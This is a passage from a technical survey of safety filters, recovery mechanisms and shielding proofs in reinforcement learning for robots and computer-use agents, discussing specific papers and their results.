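The 5% miss rate applies to a single action. Mootz and colleagues prove that an agent which starts in a recoverable state leaves the recoverable states in one step with probability at most δ, but the risk grows over many steps. If one in 20 of the cart's proposed actions is dangerous and the filter misses 5% of those, a cart that acts ten times a second makes a dangerous move every 40 seconds on average. The designer can choose a smaller δ, but this requires more examples of danger, at least 99 for a miss rate of 1% and 999,999 for one in a million.

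In *Reachability Barrier Networks*, Kim, Sharpless and colleagues (2025) calibrate a network's values rather than its classifications of actions. Their system has three cars that must not collide and nine state variables in total. They simulated runs from 3 million starting states, compared the closest approach in each run with the network's prediction, and lowered the network's output until its "safe" classifications were correct with a probability of about 99%. Before this correction, 0.8% to 2.2% of test runs started in a state that the network classified as safe and ended in a collision. After it, none did, but the network wrongly classified the starting state as unsafe in 7% to 16% of runs, up from none.

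Kim and colleagues note that their result assumes exchangeable data, a known model and perfect knowledge of the cars' positions. At the most aggressive setting, real robots still had 1.8 collisions a minute with a filter that used their network, compared with 7.4 without a filter. More than half of the collisions with the filter happened outside the range of states covered in training.

Calibration limits the filter's misses but not how many harmless actions it refuses. Many filters for camera-equipped robots work from a latent, a compressed description that a network extracts from the image. Suppose the cart's latent keeps the distance but loses the speed. Coasting is harmless for a cart parked at 3.5 m but makes failure unavoidable for one passing the same point at 3.7 m/s. The filter can't tell the two carts apart, so it must either refuse coasting for both or allow it for both.

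Mootz and colleagues measure this problem by grouping similar latents and actions into cells and counting the share of safe actions in cells with at least one dangerous action. A filter that treats all actions in a cell alike must refuse at least this share of safe actions to refuse every dangerous action in the data. They compared three ways of training the latent on a visual navigation task, with the same limit on misses. A separate network trained only to recognise danger had the lowest share. Its filter also refused the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals.

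### A long-run error rate

Successive states in a run are not exchangeable, because each one depends on the one before. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, therefore use a version of conformal prediction that adjusts the filter while it is running. The filter predicts the safety value of the proposed action, subtracts a margin, and switches to a learned safe policy if the result is too low. One step later, it recalculates the value from the state it has reached. If the prediction was too high by more than the margin, this counts as an error. The filter picks the margin so that a share αₜ of its past overestimates were larger, and after each step it updates this share:

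αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ).

Here α is the target error rate, λ controls the speed of adjustment, and errₜ is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise. In one experiment, α is 0.2 and λ is 0.05. An error then lowers αₜ by 0.04, which widens the margin, and a correct prediction raises it by 0.01. Four correct predictions offset one error, so in the long run errors can make up at most about a fifth of all steps, even if the dynamics change halfway through.

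A bound on the long-run error rate is a much weaker guarantee than safety at every step, because a single step is enough to cause a crash and the errors can come at the worst moment. If αₜ is 0.2, five errors in a row reduce it to zero, and the filter then switches to the safe policy regardless of the network's prediction. At ten steps a second, those five errors take half a second, during which a cart moving at 4 m/s travels 2 m. A long run of correct predictions raises αₜ, so it then takes even more errors to trigger the switch.

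Huriot and colleagues also measure the network's errors largely against its own outputs, by comparing one output with a later value that depends largely on the same network. If the network gives consistent safe ratings to a series of states from which failure is unavoidable, the filter records no errors. They therefore call their guarantee soft and don't assume that the learned safe policy is actually safe.

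Their experiments measure safety with the same network. In a Safety Gymnasium task in which a car drives to goals among obstacles, the network classified 140 out of 1,000 steps as unsafe with a fixed threshold and between 20 and 54 with the adaptive one, depending on α. The adaptive threshold is a clear improvement by this measure, which doesn't count collisions. The car reached about six goals per run without a filter and about one with either filter.

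### Learning behind a perfect filter

A filter that blocks dangerous actions might also prevent an agent from learning the best policy. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that a perfect filter doesn't. They treat the filter φ as part of the environment. In the resulting **filtered Markov decision process**, the agent may propose any action a, but the environment responds to φ(s, a):

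p_φ(s′ | s, a) = p(s′ | s, φ(s, a)) and r_φ(s, a) = r(s, φ(s, a)).

The theorem has four premises.

1. Every training episode starts in the maximal safe set. This is the viability kernel, and no filter can save an agent that starts outside it.
2. A perfect filter exists. In every state of the maximal safe set, it outputs only actions that are certain to keep the agent in the set, and it never changes an action that already does so. The filter itself stays the same over time.
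3. The transition probabilities and rewards don't change over time, and the rewards have an upper and a lower limit. A floor that becomes wet during training breaks this premise.
4. The maximal safe set is closed and not empty, and the functions involved are mathematically well behaved. The set is empty if, for example, Gaussian noise can carry the agent from any state into the failure set.

Under these premises, the agent never leaves the maximal safe set during training, whatever learning algorithm it uses. An algorithm that converges on ordinary Markov decision processes with bounded rewards also converges on the filtered process if it still explores enough. A policy whose return is nearly optimal in the filtered process is equally close to the best return of any safe policy, as long as the same filter stays in place after training.

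The safety claim follows from the usual argument for invariant sets. The claim about return holds because a perfect filter maps the set of all actions onto the set of safe actions, so choosing the best action behind the filter is the same as choosing the best safe action. Both problems therefore have the same Bellman equation, which has only one solution because of discounting.

If the filter sometimes blocks safe actions, as the cart's barrier filter with α = 1 does, the agent is still safe, but it may not learn the best policy. The theorem also doesn't cover how long learning takes.

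### Two learned filters for a simulated car

Oh and colleagues tested these claims on a simulated car in two Safety Gymnasium tasks. In Goal, the car drives to a target without touching four pillars or a surrounding wall. In Circle, it earns reward for driving fast along a circle inside a wall. They trained each method five times with different random seeds, for 100,000 steps in Goal and 150,000 in Circle. The car observes 72 numbers in Goal and 40 in Circle, which is far too many for a grid, so they used reinforcement learning to train both a fallback policy and a network that estimates the safety value.

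They built two filters from these. The value filter switches to the fallback if the network's estimate is too low. The rollout filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback. It accepts the action only if the simulated car almost stops within that time without a violation.

| | Value filter | Rollout filter |
|---|---|---|
| What it trusts | the network's estimate of future safety | the simulator's prediction of the next 100 steps |
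| Effect of a learning error | may accept a dangerous action | may refuse a harmless action |
| Violations during training | some, but fewer than without a filter | none in either task |

The value filter still allowed violations, even though Oh and colleagues had tuned its threshold for each task. When the network overestimates the safety of a state, nothing else in the filter corrects the error. The rollout filter uses learning only to suggest a fallback, which it then checks in simulation. If the fallback doesn't stop the simulated car in time, the filter rejects the action. A predictive safety filter works the same way, with standing still as its terminal set, so the car always has a tested way to stop.

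Filtering did not reduce the return. In Goal, the two filters did about equally well, and in Circle the agent earned more with the rollout filter than with the value filter or no filter. The theorem doesn't predict this advantage, since a filter can only remove options. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter kept the agent from collecting unproductive experience at the wall. The safety argument also applies to the rollout filter, but the theorem's guarantee about return doesn't, because this filter can reject safe actions and so isn't perfect.

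The count of zero violations also covers only the training of the driving policy. Oh and colleagues first trained the fallback for 2 million steps in the simulator, and the count excludes any collisions during that stage.

The rollout check relies on strong assumptions about the simulator. The filter runs its rollouts in the same simulator that moves the car, so its predictions have no modelling error. It must be able to copy the car's complete state, simulate a future and then restore that state. A single rollout is enough only if the simulator is deterministic. A stopped car must also stay safe indefinitely, which is true among fixed pillars but not on a road with other traffic.

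On a real machine, the rollout would use a model that is at best approximately right. Suppose the cart is 5.2 m from the wall and moving at 4 m/s on a wet floor, but the filter simulates a dry one. The policy proposes to coast for a tenth of a second, which would bring the cart to 4.8 m from the wall. The filter accepts because the simulated cart can then stop within 4 m. On the wet floor the cart needs 5 m, so it hits the wall at 0.8 m/s. It could have stopped in time if it had braked immediately instead of coasting.

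## How recovery mechanisms are built and measured

A safety filter with an imperfect model or network will sometimes let an agent into a hazardous state, and the agent then needs a way back to safety. Most recovery mechanisms have four parts. A detector estimates how dangerous the situation is, and a trigger threshold sets how much danger justifies intervening. A recovery policy then takes over from the **task policy**, which does the agent's ordinary work, and a hand-back rule determines when the task policy regains control.

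The cart's detector could compute the spare distance d − v²/4, the distance that would remain after full braking on a dry floor. The recovery policy could push back as hard as possible. The threshold is harder to choose. At 4 m/s, a coasting cart covers 0.4 m between decisions. With a threshold of 0.1 m, its spare distance could drop from 0.15 m, where there is no alarm, to −0.25 m, where a crash is certain. The threshold therefore has to be at least 0.4 m at that speed, but each extra centimetre leaves the cart less freedom to work near the wall.

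A poorly chosen hand-back rule can also cause repeated switching between the two policies. Suppose the task policy always drives at the wall and regains control as soon as the spare distance exceeds 0.4 m. The cart would repeatedly stop about 0.4 m from the wall, back off slightly, and roll forwards again. With a hand-back distance of 2 m, the cart would switch policies less often, but the recovery policy would stay in control for longer each time.

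### Recovery RL

In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) trained both the detector and the recovery policy from data, and much later work follows their design. Their detector is a **risk critic**, a network that estimates the discounted probability that the agent will violate a constraint if it takes action a in state s:

Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) γ E[Q(s′, a′)].

Here c is 1 if the state s violates the constraint and 0 otherwise, and a′ is the action the agent takes next. If a violation is certain in n steps, Q equals γⁿ. The cart at 3.5 m and 4 m/s crashes on the thirteenth step even under full braking, so with γ = 0.9 its risk is about 0.25.

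At each step, the task policy proposes an action. If the action's Q is above a threshold ε, the agent instead takes an action from the recovery policy, which has learned to choose actions with low Q. The task policy regains control as soon as it proposes an action with Q at or below ε, so no separate rule is needed to hand control back.

The critic needs examples of violations to learn to predict them, so Thananjeyan and colleagues collected some beforehand, for instance by steering the agent into the nearest obstacle. For a task in which a robot pulls one block out from among others, they used 20,000 recorded steps, although 1,000 were enough for good performance. The method did much worse when they did not train the critic in advance.

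When the recovery policy overrides an action, the learning algorithm has to store either the proposed action or the executed one with the outcome. Thananjeyan and colleagues store the action that the task policy proposed. If the task policy proposes that a cart coast and the recovery policy brakes instead, the algorithm records coasting as the action and slowing down as the outcome. This misrepresents the physics, but it correctly describes what happens whenever the task policy proposes coasting in that state. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed its task.

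Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL on six simulated tasks, with ten random seeds each, and measured successes per violation. Its ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. On a physical surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images, the ratio was about 3 times as high, over three runs per method. The ratio is convenient but doesn't show scale, since 200 successes with 20 violations score about the same as 2,000 with 200.

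In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened. The detector had flagged the danger, but either it did so too late or the recovery policy was unable to prevent the violation. Thananjeyan and colleagues find this encouraging because the same signal could alert a human supervisor, though that would help only if the person had enough time to react. They leave formal guarantees to future work, and some later recovery methods have safety theorems.

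### Detectors and their errors

A critic that estimates risk from the agent's current behaviour can overestimate how dangerous a state is. A cart that has not yet learned to brake will crash even from 10 m away, so the critic rates 10 m as dangerous. The recovery policy then keeps the cart out of the region where it would learn to brake. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) instead train the critic to estimate the risk if the recovery policy took over after the proposed action. With a recovery policy that brakes fully, a cart at 4 m/s is safe 4 m or more from the wall, so the task policy can explore much closer to it.

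Zhang and colleagues also derive a threshold. They assume that nothing in the environment is random, that the recovery policy is the best possible, and that failure always occurs within H steps once it is unavoidable. Under these assumptions, an action that makes failure unavoidable has a risk of at least γᴴ, where γ is the discount factor, while any other action has a risk of zero. A cart with a top speed of 4 m/s crashes within 2 seconds once a crash is unavoidable, so H is 20. With γ = 0.9 the threshold is 0.12. With γ = 0.5 it would be about one in a million, which a trained network could hardly distinguish from zero. The discount factor therefore affects how much error the detector can tolerate.

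Newer detectors also try to predict the scene that an action will produce. *WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a robot policy that can generate a rough picture of the scene after a proposed sequence of movements. A small network uses that picture, the current camera views and the commands to rate the danger. If the rating reaches a threshold, the arm retreats a limited distance and the policy proposes a new sequence. In simulation, the robot stops after three rejected sequences in a row. In new scenes of the tasks used for training, the share of trials with a hazardous event fell from 27.0% to 10.8%, with no loss of task success. In tests with staged hazards on a real arm, the number of trials with a hazardous event fell from 43 to 6 out of 60.

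The detector's balanced accuracy was 92.1%, which is the average of the share of dangerous sequences it flags and the share of harmless ones it passes. Suppose both shares are 92.1% and one sequence in 100 is dangerous. Out of 10,000 sequences, the detector would flag about 92 of the 100 dangerous ones and 780 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Roughly nine in ten alarms would be false, and each false alarm would trigger an unnecessary retreat. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but increase misses, and the recovery policy does not run after a miss.

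### SafeExplorer's falls

Relabelling works for learning algorithms that can use data from any policy. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm that Daneshmand and colleagues compare SafeExplorer with, updates a policy from that policy's own runs, so the update is biased if a recovery controller produced part of a run.

SafeExplorer hands control to a recovery controller whenever the robot's height and tilt are too far from upright, and hands it back once they are close enough again. The permitted distance grows during training, so at first the controller steps in at the slightest wobble. SafeExplorer leaves the controller's actions out of the update but counts the reward of the whole run:

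∇J = E[ R · Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ], summed only over steps in the safe region.

J is the expected return, R is the return of one run, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the task policy's parameters. The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of the task policy's choices, the controller's choices and the state transitions. Only the task policy's choice probabilities depend on its parameters, so the other factors drop out of the gradient of the log-probability. The formula works even for a controller that always takes the same action in a given state, where the usual statistical correction is undefined.

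SafeExplorer makes two other changes. First, it counts no reward during a successful recovery, and if the recovery takes k steps, it sets the value of the state where the recovery began to γᵏ times the value of the state where the task policy resumes. With γ = 0.99, a 159-step recovery reduces the value to about a fifth, which gives the agent a strong reason to avoid needing one. Second, the task policy learns to imitate the controller's actions, but only those from successful recoveries.

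Daneshmand and colleagues tested the method on three simulated robots, using ten random seeds for each. HalfCheetah runs in a vertical plane, Ant has four legs, and Go1 is a model of a commercial four-legged robot with 12 joints. Training lasted 8 million steps for HalfCheetah and Ant and 16 million for Go1.

| | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training falls with PPO | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 |
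| Training falls with SafeExplorer | 15 | 866 | 830 |
| Reduction | 255-fold | 43-fold | 21-fold |
| Reduction if falls while training the recovery controller also count | 21-fold | 2.0-fold | 2.8-fold |
| Mean length of a recovery | 4.9 steps (0.25 s) | 159 steps (8 s) | about 20 steps (0.2 s) |
| Recoveries that ended in a fall | 0.2% | 8.7% | at most 3.0% |

SafeExplorer matched or beat PPO's reward on all three robots. Training the recovery controller beforehand took 17,723 falls on Ant, so the fourth row of the table matters as much as the third. The same controller can serve many training runs, and if 40 runs share it, the reduction on Ant is 29-fold. A laboratory could also train the controller in a padded rig, but the robot would still fall.

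PPO is also a weak baseline, since nothing but the reward discourages it from falling. Constrained Policy Optimization, which limits expected cost, fell about as rarely as SafeExplorer on HalfCheetah (17 times) and Ant (838 times). But it earned less than half of SafeExplorer's reward on Ant, and on Go1 it fell 37,364 times, more than twice as often as PPO.

The 8.7% failure rate on Ant depends on the task policy as well as the recovery controller. Daneshmand and colleagues compared one run of SafeExplorer with one run of a version that did not imitate successful recoveries. The same controller saved the robot in 91.3% of interventions in the first run and 70.4% in the second. SafeExplorer's task policy had learned to get into the kinds of unsafe situations that the controller could handle, and it triggered the controller less than half as often.

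### Recovery controllers that do harm

Daneshmand and colleagues showed that using a recovery controller can be worse than using none, in experiments on a fourth simulated robot, the two-legged Walker2D. They collected 200 states from which the walker would almost certainly fall within about 20 steps, and measured the share of those states from which each controller could prevent the fall. Then they trained the walker with each controller, keeping everything else the same.

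| Recovery controller | Training falls | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| saves 97% | 9,634 | 636 |
| none (PPO) | 37,954 | 848 |
| saves 72% | 120,080 | 29 |
| saves 58% | 115,608 | 30 |

The best controller reduced falls about fourfold but also reduced the reward by a quarter. With the two weaker controllers, falls roughly tripled and the walker learned almost nothing.

A recovery controller that prevents a fall in 72% of handovers can still increase the total number of falls if it takes over too often. Without the controller, the walker fell about once every 210 steps. If 28% of handovers end in a fall, the walker falls more often than that when handovers come more than once every 59 steps. A sensitive trigger can easily cause handovers that often, and a walker that keeps falling while the controller is active gets little practice at walking.

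A poor trigger can also cancel most of a good controller's benefit. In an earlier version, the detector combined height and tilt in a way that let a walker collapse straight down without triggering it. In those runs, 61% of falls happened in episodes where the controller never took over. With this detector, the controller that saved 97% of walkers still left 33,000 to 35,500 falls, not much below PPO's figure. Daneshmand and colleagues fixed this by measuring how far the walker was from falling in each direction.

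The paper recommends testing a controller on states from which the robot would otherwise fall before using it in training. The controller's training score did not predict how well it would do. The paper also limits its claims to simulation, cautioning that fewer simulated falls do not guarantee safety in the real world and that the method does not replace emergency stops, human supervision or formal validation. Running Ant for eight million steps on a physical robot would also take about 111 hours.

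### Rolling back a robot arm

A robot can return to a place where it was recently safe instead of learning how to get out of trouble. *SafeLoop* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds such a **rollback** mechanism to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. The model stays unchanged. A separate network estimates how likely a hazard is in the near future and how soon it would occur. It does this for the robot's body, which may collide or get stuck, and for objects, which may drop or topple.

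About once a second, a small decision network uses these estimates to choose between carrying on, recording the current joint positions as a checkpoint, and rolling back. In a rollback, the arm moves along a collision-checked path to the recorded checkpoint with the lowest estimated risk. The model then tries again from there, and it may do something different because it picks its movements partly at random. If it keeps making the same mistake, the arm could go back and forth indefinitely, so Lou and colleagues limit how often it can roll back.

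The experiments covered 24 simulated tasks with 16 seeds each. The table shows results for one of the models, PI-0. SAFE is an earlier detector that predicts failures from the model's internal activity.

| Response to danger | Tasks completed | Runs with a body hazard | Runs with an object hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 59.4% | 20.8% | 30.2% |
| try another movement on the spot | 60.4% | 16.6% | 13.5% |
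| SAFE, then stop | 56.3% | 4.7% | 10.7% |
| SAFE, then backtrack | 58.0% | 4.4% | 9.9% |
| rollback at fixed risk thresholds | 58.3% | 7.3% | 8.9% |
| SafeLoop's learned rollback | 59.6% | 5.2% | 6.8% |

Trying another movement from the same position did little to reduce body hazards. Lou and colleagues explain that another movement may not free an arm that is already wedged, whereas a rollback pulls it out. SAFE with backtracking had the fewest body hazards but more object hazards than SafeLoop, because its risk score often rose only after an object had fallen. In real-robot tests on three tasks with 25 runs each, SafeLoop reduced hazards by about 78% with similar task success.

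Hazardous events fell from 1.21 to 0.22 per 1,000 steps, but this counts only the original model's steps and leaves out the time an arm spends on rollbacks. The simulation can also restore a saved state if the arm can't get back by moving, which a real robot can't do.

### Recovery on a computer

Rollback should be easier in software, which often has an undo command, but it can be hard to verify. When a computer-use agent (a language model that operates a desktop with mouse and keyboard) tries to undo a mistake, the screen may look exactly as it did before even though a hidden settings file has changed.

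In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) test recovery by replay. They take a run in which the agent completed its task, repeat its actions several times, and keep the run only if every repeat succeeds. They then stop the run partway, lead the agent off course for a few steps, and let it try to return to the point where it left. Finally, they replay the remaining actions of the original run. The recovery counts as successful if the agent returns to a matching screen and the replayed actions complete the task.

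Agents rarely went back without special instructions. When Bang and colleagues told them to recover and described the state to return to, their success rate rose more than tenfold, so the agents did have some ability to recover.

In a separate experiment, Bang and colleagues measured how much perfect recovery would help by returning agents exactly to an earlier point in tasks they had failed. With the same number of retries, restarting one step before the error solved more tasks than restarting from the beginning, especially when the agent had few retries. But when agents had to find their own way back, poor recovery could derail a run, much as a weak controller derailed the walker.

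Replay requires a known state to return to. After real harm, there may be several acceptable outcomes and no way back to the original state. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that installs a routine update from a server that attackers have taken over, which makes the computer part of a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. The agent could cut the network connection and kill the malicious process, which is quick, restore a backup, which may lose recent work, or wipe the disk and change every password.

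Their benchmark, BackBench, consists of 50 tasks of this kind on an Ubuntu desktop, including recovering files, dealing with exposed personal data and removing malicious processes. To find out what people want from a recovery, Li and colleagues asked them to compare written plans and explain their choices. From the explanations they drew up eight criteria:

- how thoroughly the plan deals with the harm
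- how well it targets the main problem
- how likely it is to work
- how quickly the agent can carry it out
- whether it prevents a recurrence
- whether it avoids new harm
- how well it keeps people informed
- whether it respects the user's choices

Raters then scored the plans in 1,130 pairs on these criteria and chose the better plan in each pair. Two people independently rated 130 of the pairs, and their agreement was low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.15 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Li and colleagues conclude that recovery involves trade-offs with no single correct answer. Some of the disagreement may also arise because technical plans are hard to judge from written descriptions.

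Overall, the raters preferred fast, targeted plans to thorough ones. Li and colleagues trained a model on these judgments to choose among an agent's candidate plans. In human comparisons, the resulting recoveries scored 120 Elo points above the unaided agent's and 45 points above those of an agent that used the written criteria. These leads correspond to winning about 67% and 56% of comparisons.

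Recovery starts after a person or system has noticed the harm. Li and colleagues assume a perfect detector to study recovery separately from detection. In their example, however, the agent had no sign that anything was wrong, because every step of the update looked safe.

### What rollback cannot undo

Suppose a computer-use agent emails a customer list to the wrong person. Restoring the computer to its state before the mistake removes the message from the sender's machine but not from the recipient's. This could still pass Bang and colleagues' replay test as a complete recovery, because the screen would match and the rest of the task might not depend on the email.

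Li and colleagues include data leaks among their harmful states. They count a state as safe once the agent has mitigated the harm "to the extent possible", so an agent can reach a safe state while a stranger still has the leaked data. This is a reasonable goal after a mistake, but it doesn't require the agent to undo the harm.

Sometimes the agent can make up for an action it can't reverse. If the leaked file contains passwords, the agent can change them, which makes the stranger's copy useless. If the file contains medical records, there is nothing comparable to change. The agent can tell the people affected and prevent further leaks, but it can't make the information private again.

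Robots can also cause harm that recovery can't undo. SafeLoop's rollback returns the arm to its earlier position but can't repair a glass the arm has broken, and Lou and colleagues count such changes as hazards or failures even if the arm recovers. When a single action can cause irreversible harm, faster recovery doesn't help, so the check has to come before the action. For example, the agent can ask the user to confirm the recipient before sending the list.

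### Choosing a measure

The studies measure recovery in different ways, and each measure leaves something out.

| Measure | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery time | Ant's recoveries took 159 steps on average | how often the agent needs to recover, and what happens on the way |
| Recovery success rate | the controller saved Ant in 91.3% of interventions | hazards that never set off the detector |
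| Falls or violations | Ant fell 866 times during training | whether the agent does anything useful, and falls in earlier training |
| Side effects | SafeLoop's object hazards, and the scores for new harm that Li and colleagues' raters gave to written plans | effects that nobody thought to check |
| Task reward | Ant earned 2,698 points per episode | harm that the reward doesn't penalise |

Recovery time is a poor predictor of the number of falls. Go1's recoveries took a fortieth as long as Ant's, but both robots fell more than 800 times. Go1 did, however, train for twice as many steps. An average over successful recoveries alone would also be biased because it would exclude failed attempts.

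A low number of falls can be equally misleading. In one test, Daneshmand and colleagues kept Ant's safe region small throughout training instead of letting it grow. Ant fell only four times in 8 million steps, but it scored 990 points per episode instead of 2,698. It gets one point per step for staying upright, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, so it could have scored about as much by standing still.

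## Proofs that depend on being able to recover

A recovery mechanism can support a proof of safety without ever running. Suppose the cart has a learned driving policy that nobody can analyse and a simple backup policy that brakes as hard as it can until the cart stops. The designer can let the learned policy drive as long as the backup policy could still stop the cart in time. The proof then has to cover only the backup policy, and the learned policy can be any neural network.

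### Keeping a way back

Engineers used this idea long before they applied it to learning agents. In 1998, Danbing Seto, Bruce Krogh and colleagues described the Simplex architecture, which lets engineers upgrade a machine's control software while the machine is running. A new, unproven controller runs the machine while an older, trusted one stands by. A monitor switches to the trusted controller before the new one can take the machine into a state the trusted one couldn't handle. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) traces shielding in reinforcement learning back to this design.

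*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) applies **model predictive shielding** to learned policies. The method needs a model of the dynamics, a backup policy, and a set I that the backup policy keeps invariant and that contains no failure states. A state is **recoverable** if the backup policy can reach I from it within N steps without passing through a failure state. Before each step, the shield predicts which state the learned policy's action would lead to. If that state is recoverable, the learned policy acts. Otherwise, the backup policy does.

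For the cart on a dry floor, I can be "standing still, not past the wall". If the cart acts ten times a second and never exceeds 4 m/s, N = 20 is enough, and the recoverable states are those with d ≥ v²/4. Suppose the cart is 4.5 m from the wall, moving towards it at 4 m/s, and the learned policy selects coasting. After one step the cart would be 4.1 m away and could still stop in time, so the shield allows it. A second step would bring the cart to 3.7 m, less than the 4 m it needs to stop, so the backup policy brakes instead.

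The proof is by induction. It assumes that the agent starts in a recoverable state, then shows that if the current state is recoverable, so is the next. If the learned policy acts, the next state is recoverable because the shield has just checked it. If the backup policy acts from outside I, the agent is on a path that reaches I in at most N steps, and each step leaves one fewer to go. If the backup policy acts inside I, the agent stays in I, where every state is recoverable in zero steps. The agent therefore never fails, because it is always in a recoverable state and no recoverable state is a failure. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) summarises the argument by saying that recoverable states are safe and the backup policy never leads out of them.

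The recoverable states form an invariant set under the shielded policy, but nobody has to compute that set in advance. The shield simulates only one path per step. The rollout filter by Oh et al. does the same with a learned backup policy.

The cart can drive for years without returning to a standstill, as long as it could stop at every moment. A faster recovery gives the shielded cart more freedom but doesn't make it safer, since within the model it never crashes anyway. With a backup policy that brakes at only 1 m/s², a cart moving at 4 m/s would have to stay 8 m from the wall instead of 4 m. The frequency of hazards doesn't matter either, because the shield checks every entry into a hazardous state beforehand.

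All this assumes that the model predicts the next state exactly. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends the method to random disturbances. These disturbances prevent the agent from staying exactly at a resting point, so the backup policy needs an invariant set around that point. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall (2026) argues that this extension relies on heuristics that break the guarantee, and proposes a shield for agents that have to learn their dynamics.

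### A way back with high probability

A **Gaussian process** estimates an unknown function from examples and gives each prediction a mean and a standard deviation. Goodall's shield uses one Gaussian process for each state variable to predict how that variable will change over the next step, given the current state and action. The standard deviation is large where the agent has little experience.

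The shield uses these predictions to simulate the recovery. It propagates a distribution over states from each step to the next and computes an ellipsoid that contains the likely states at each step. It accepts the learned policy's action if every ellipsoid lies inside the safe set and the last one lies inside I. For example, suppose the shield predicts that the cart would come to rest 0.3 m from the wall, with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. For a risk of one in 10,000, the margin must be about 3.7 standard deviations, or 0.37 m, so the shield rejects the action. After more data reduce the standard deviation to 0.05 m, it accepts the same action.

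Because the agent's future is uncertain, the definition of a recoverable state needs a probability. A state is **ε-recoverable** if, when the learned policy takes one action there and the backup policy then takes over,

P(sₖ ∉ F for all k ≤ N, and sₖ ∈ I for some k ≤ N) ≥ 1 − ε.

The main theorem assumes that the agent starts in I, that the backup policy keeps it in I whatever the permitted disturbances do, and that I contains no failure states. If the shield lets the learned policy act at step t only in εₜ-recoverable states, then

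P(failure within T steps) ≤ ε₀ + ε₁ + … + ε_T.

The proof follows the earlier induction, except that each approval now has a small chance of being wrong. If no approval is wrong, the agent always has a way back and never fails. The chance that at least one approval is wrong is at most the sum of each approval's chance of being wrong.

With εₜ fixed at one in 10,000, the bound is 2% over 200 steps and 10% over 1,000. A guarantee with no time limit needs values of εₜ that shrink fast enough for their infinite sum to stay finite, such as εₜ = 6ε/(π²(t + 1)²), which adds up to ε. If ε is 1%, the first step may carry a risk of 0.6%, but the thousandth only about six in a billion. A cart that acts ten times a second reaches the thousandth step in 100 seconds. From then on, the backup policy takes over unless the Gaussian process's predictions have extremely low uncertainty.

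Calculating with distributions makes it practical to certify such small risks. Sampling would require about 46,000 simulated recoveries without a failure before every action to certify a risk of one in 10,000 with 99% confidence. Even with distributions, choosing an action took 1.7 seconds in a timing test on a pole-balancing task with a 20-step horizon.

### What the Gaussian-process theorem assumes

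Someone has to know the agent's dynamics well enough to design the backup policy and prove that I is invariant, even though the agent itself doesn't have to know them. In the pole-balancing experiment, the policy and the proof both come from the true equations of motion. The method therefore best suits a machine that engineers understand well near its resting point and poorly elsewhere.

The Gaussian processes must also be calibrated, meaning the true next state stays within a stated multiple of the predicted uncertainty with probability at least 1 − δ. This holds under standard smoothness conditions, but an agent that has just started learning has too little data for it. The shielded agents violated their constraints early in training, before the models were calibrated.

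A third assumption is that the predicted distributions stay roughly Gaussian over the whole recovery. In one obstacle-avoidance task, sampled states failed a normality test at every step from the 12th to the 20th. With 5,000 samples, such a test detects very small deviations, so the failures may not matter much in practice. But the bound depends on the extreme tails, where small deviations matter most.

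The proof also understates the risk that an ellipsoid misses the true state, because it doesn't add up the risk across moments. Each ellipsoid covers the state at a single moment. If each has a one in 10,000 chance of missing, the chance that at least one of 20 misses could be as high as one in 500. A designer who wants the stated bound could divide the permitted risk among the 20 moments, which makes the shield more cautious.

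### Safe balancing, and a robot that barely moves

Goodall tested the shield on ten simulated tasks, with five training runs on each. By the end of training, measured safety was 100% on all ten. For four of the tasks, the table compares the shield with two algorithms that limit expected cost, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) and a version of PPO that adjusts a penalty for violations. Each cell gives the average return and the share of safe episodes.

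| Task | Bound from the theorem | Gaussian-process shield | CPO | PPO with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| balance a pole on a moving cart | 98% | 30.7, 100% | 152.0, 98.0% | 171.0, 81.1% |
| drive a weak car up a hill | 90% | 91.3, 100% | −30.4, 99.5% | 73.2, 88.4% |
| steer round an obstacle | 98% | 22.9, 100% | 15.3, 93.9% | 34.2, 0% |
| keep a one-legged robot upright | 90% | 1,000, 100% | 1,005, 97.6% | 624, 0% |

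(The results list a per-step risk of one in 100,000, but these bounds match one in 10,000, which is also the default setting.)

The new shield has an advantage over the two comparison algorithms, which start with no knowledge of the dynamics and no backup policy. Model predictive shielding, which Goodall gave the exact dynamics and an environment without noise, was also 100% safe on every task. The new shield matched or beat the return of every other perfectly safe method on seven of the ten tasks, despite noisy observations and, except on the one-legged robot, disturbances.

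In the test on Hopper, a one-legged robot, the backup policy acted at every step, so the learned policy never controlled the robot. The result looks perfect, but the robot gets one point per step for staying healthy, which adds up to 1,000 points over a full episode. Hopper has 11 observed variables and makes contact with the ground, and the largest invariant set Goodall could find for it was tiny compared with the robot's normal range of movement. Almost every state therefore counted as unrecoverable.

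Nobody had proved that this set was invariant either, so the theorem's first assumption is unproved for the most complex robot in the experiments. Goodall estimated the set by repeatedly doubling its size and simulating 256 runs each time. Even if all 256 runs stay inside, the 95% upper confidence bound on the escape rate is about 1.2%, which is far too high to support a risk of one in 10,000 per step.

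### Three levels of knowledge

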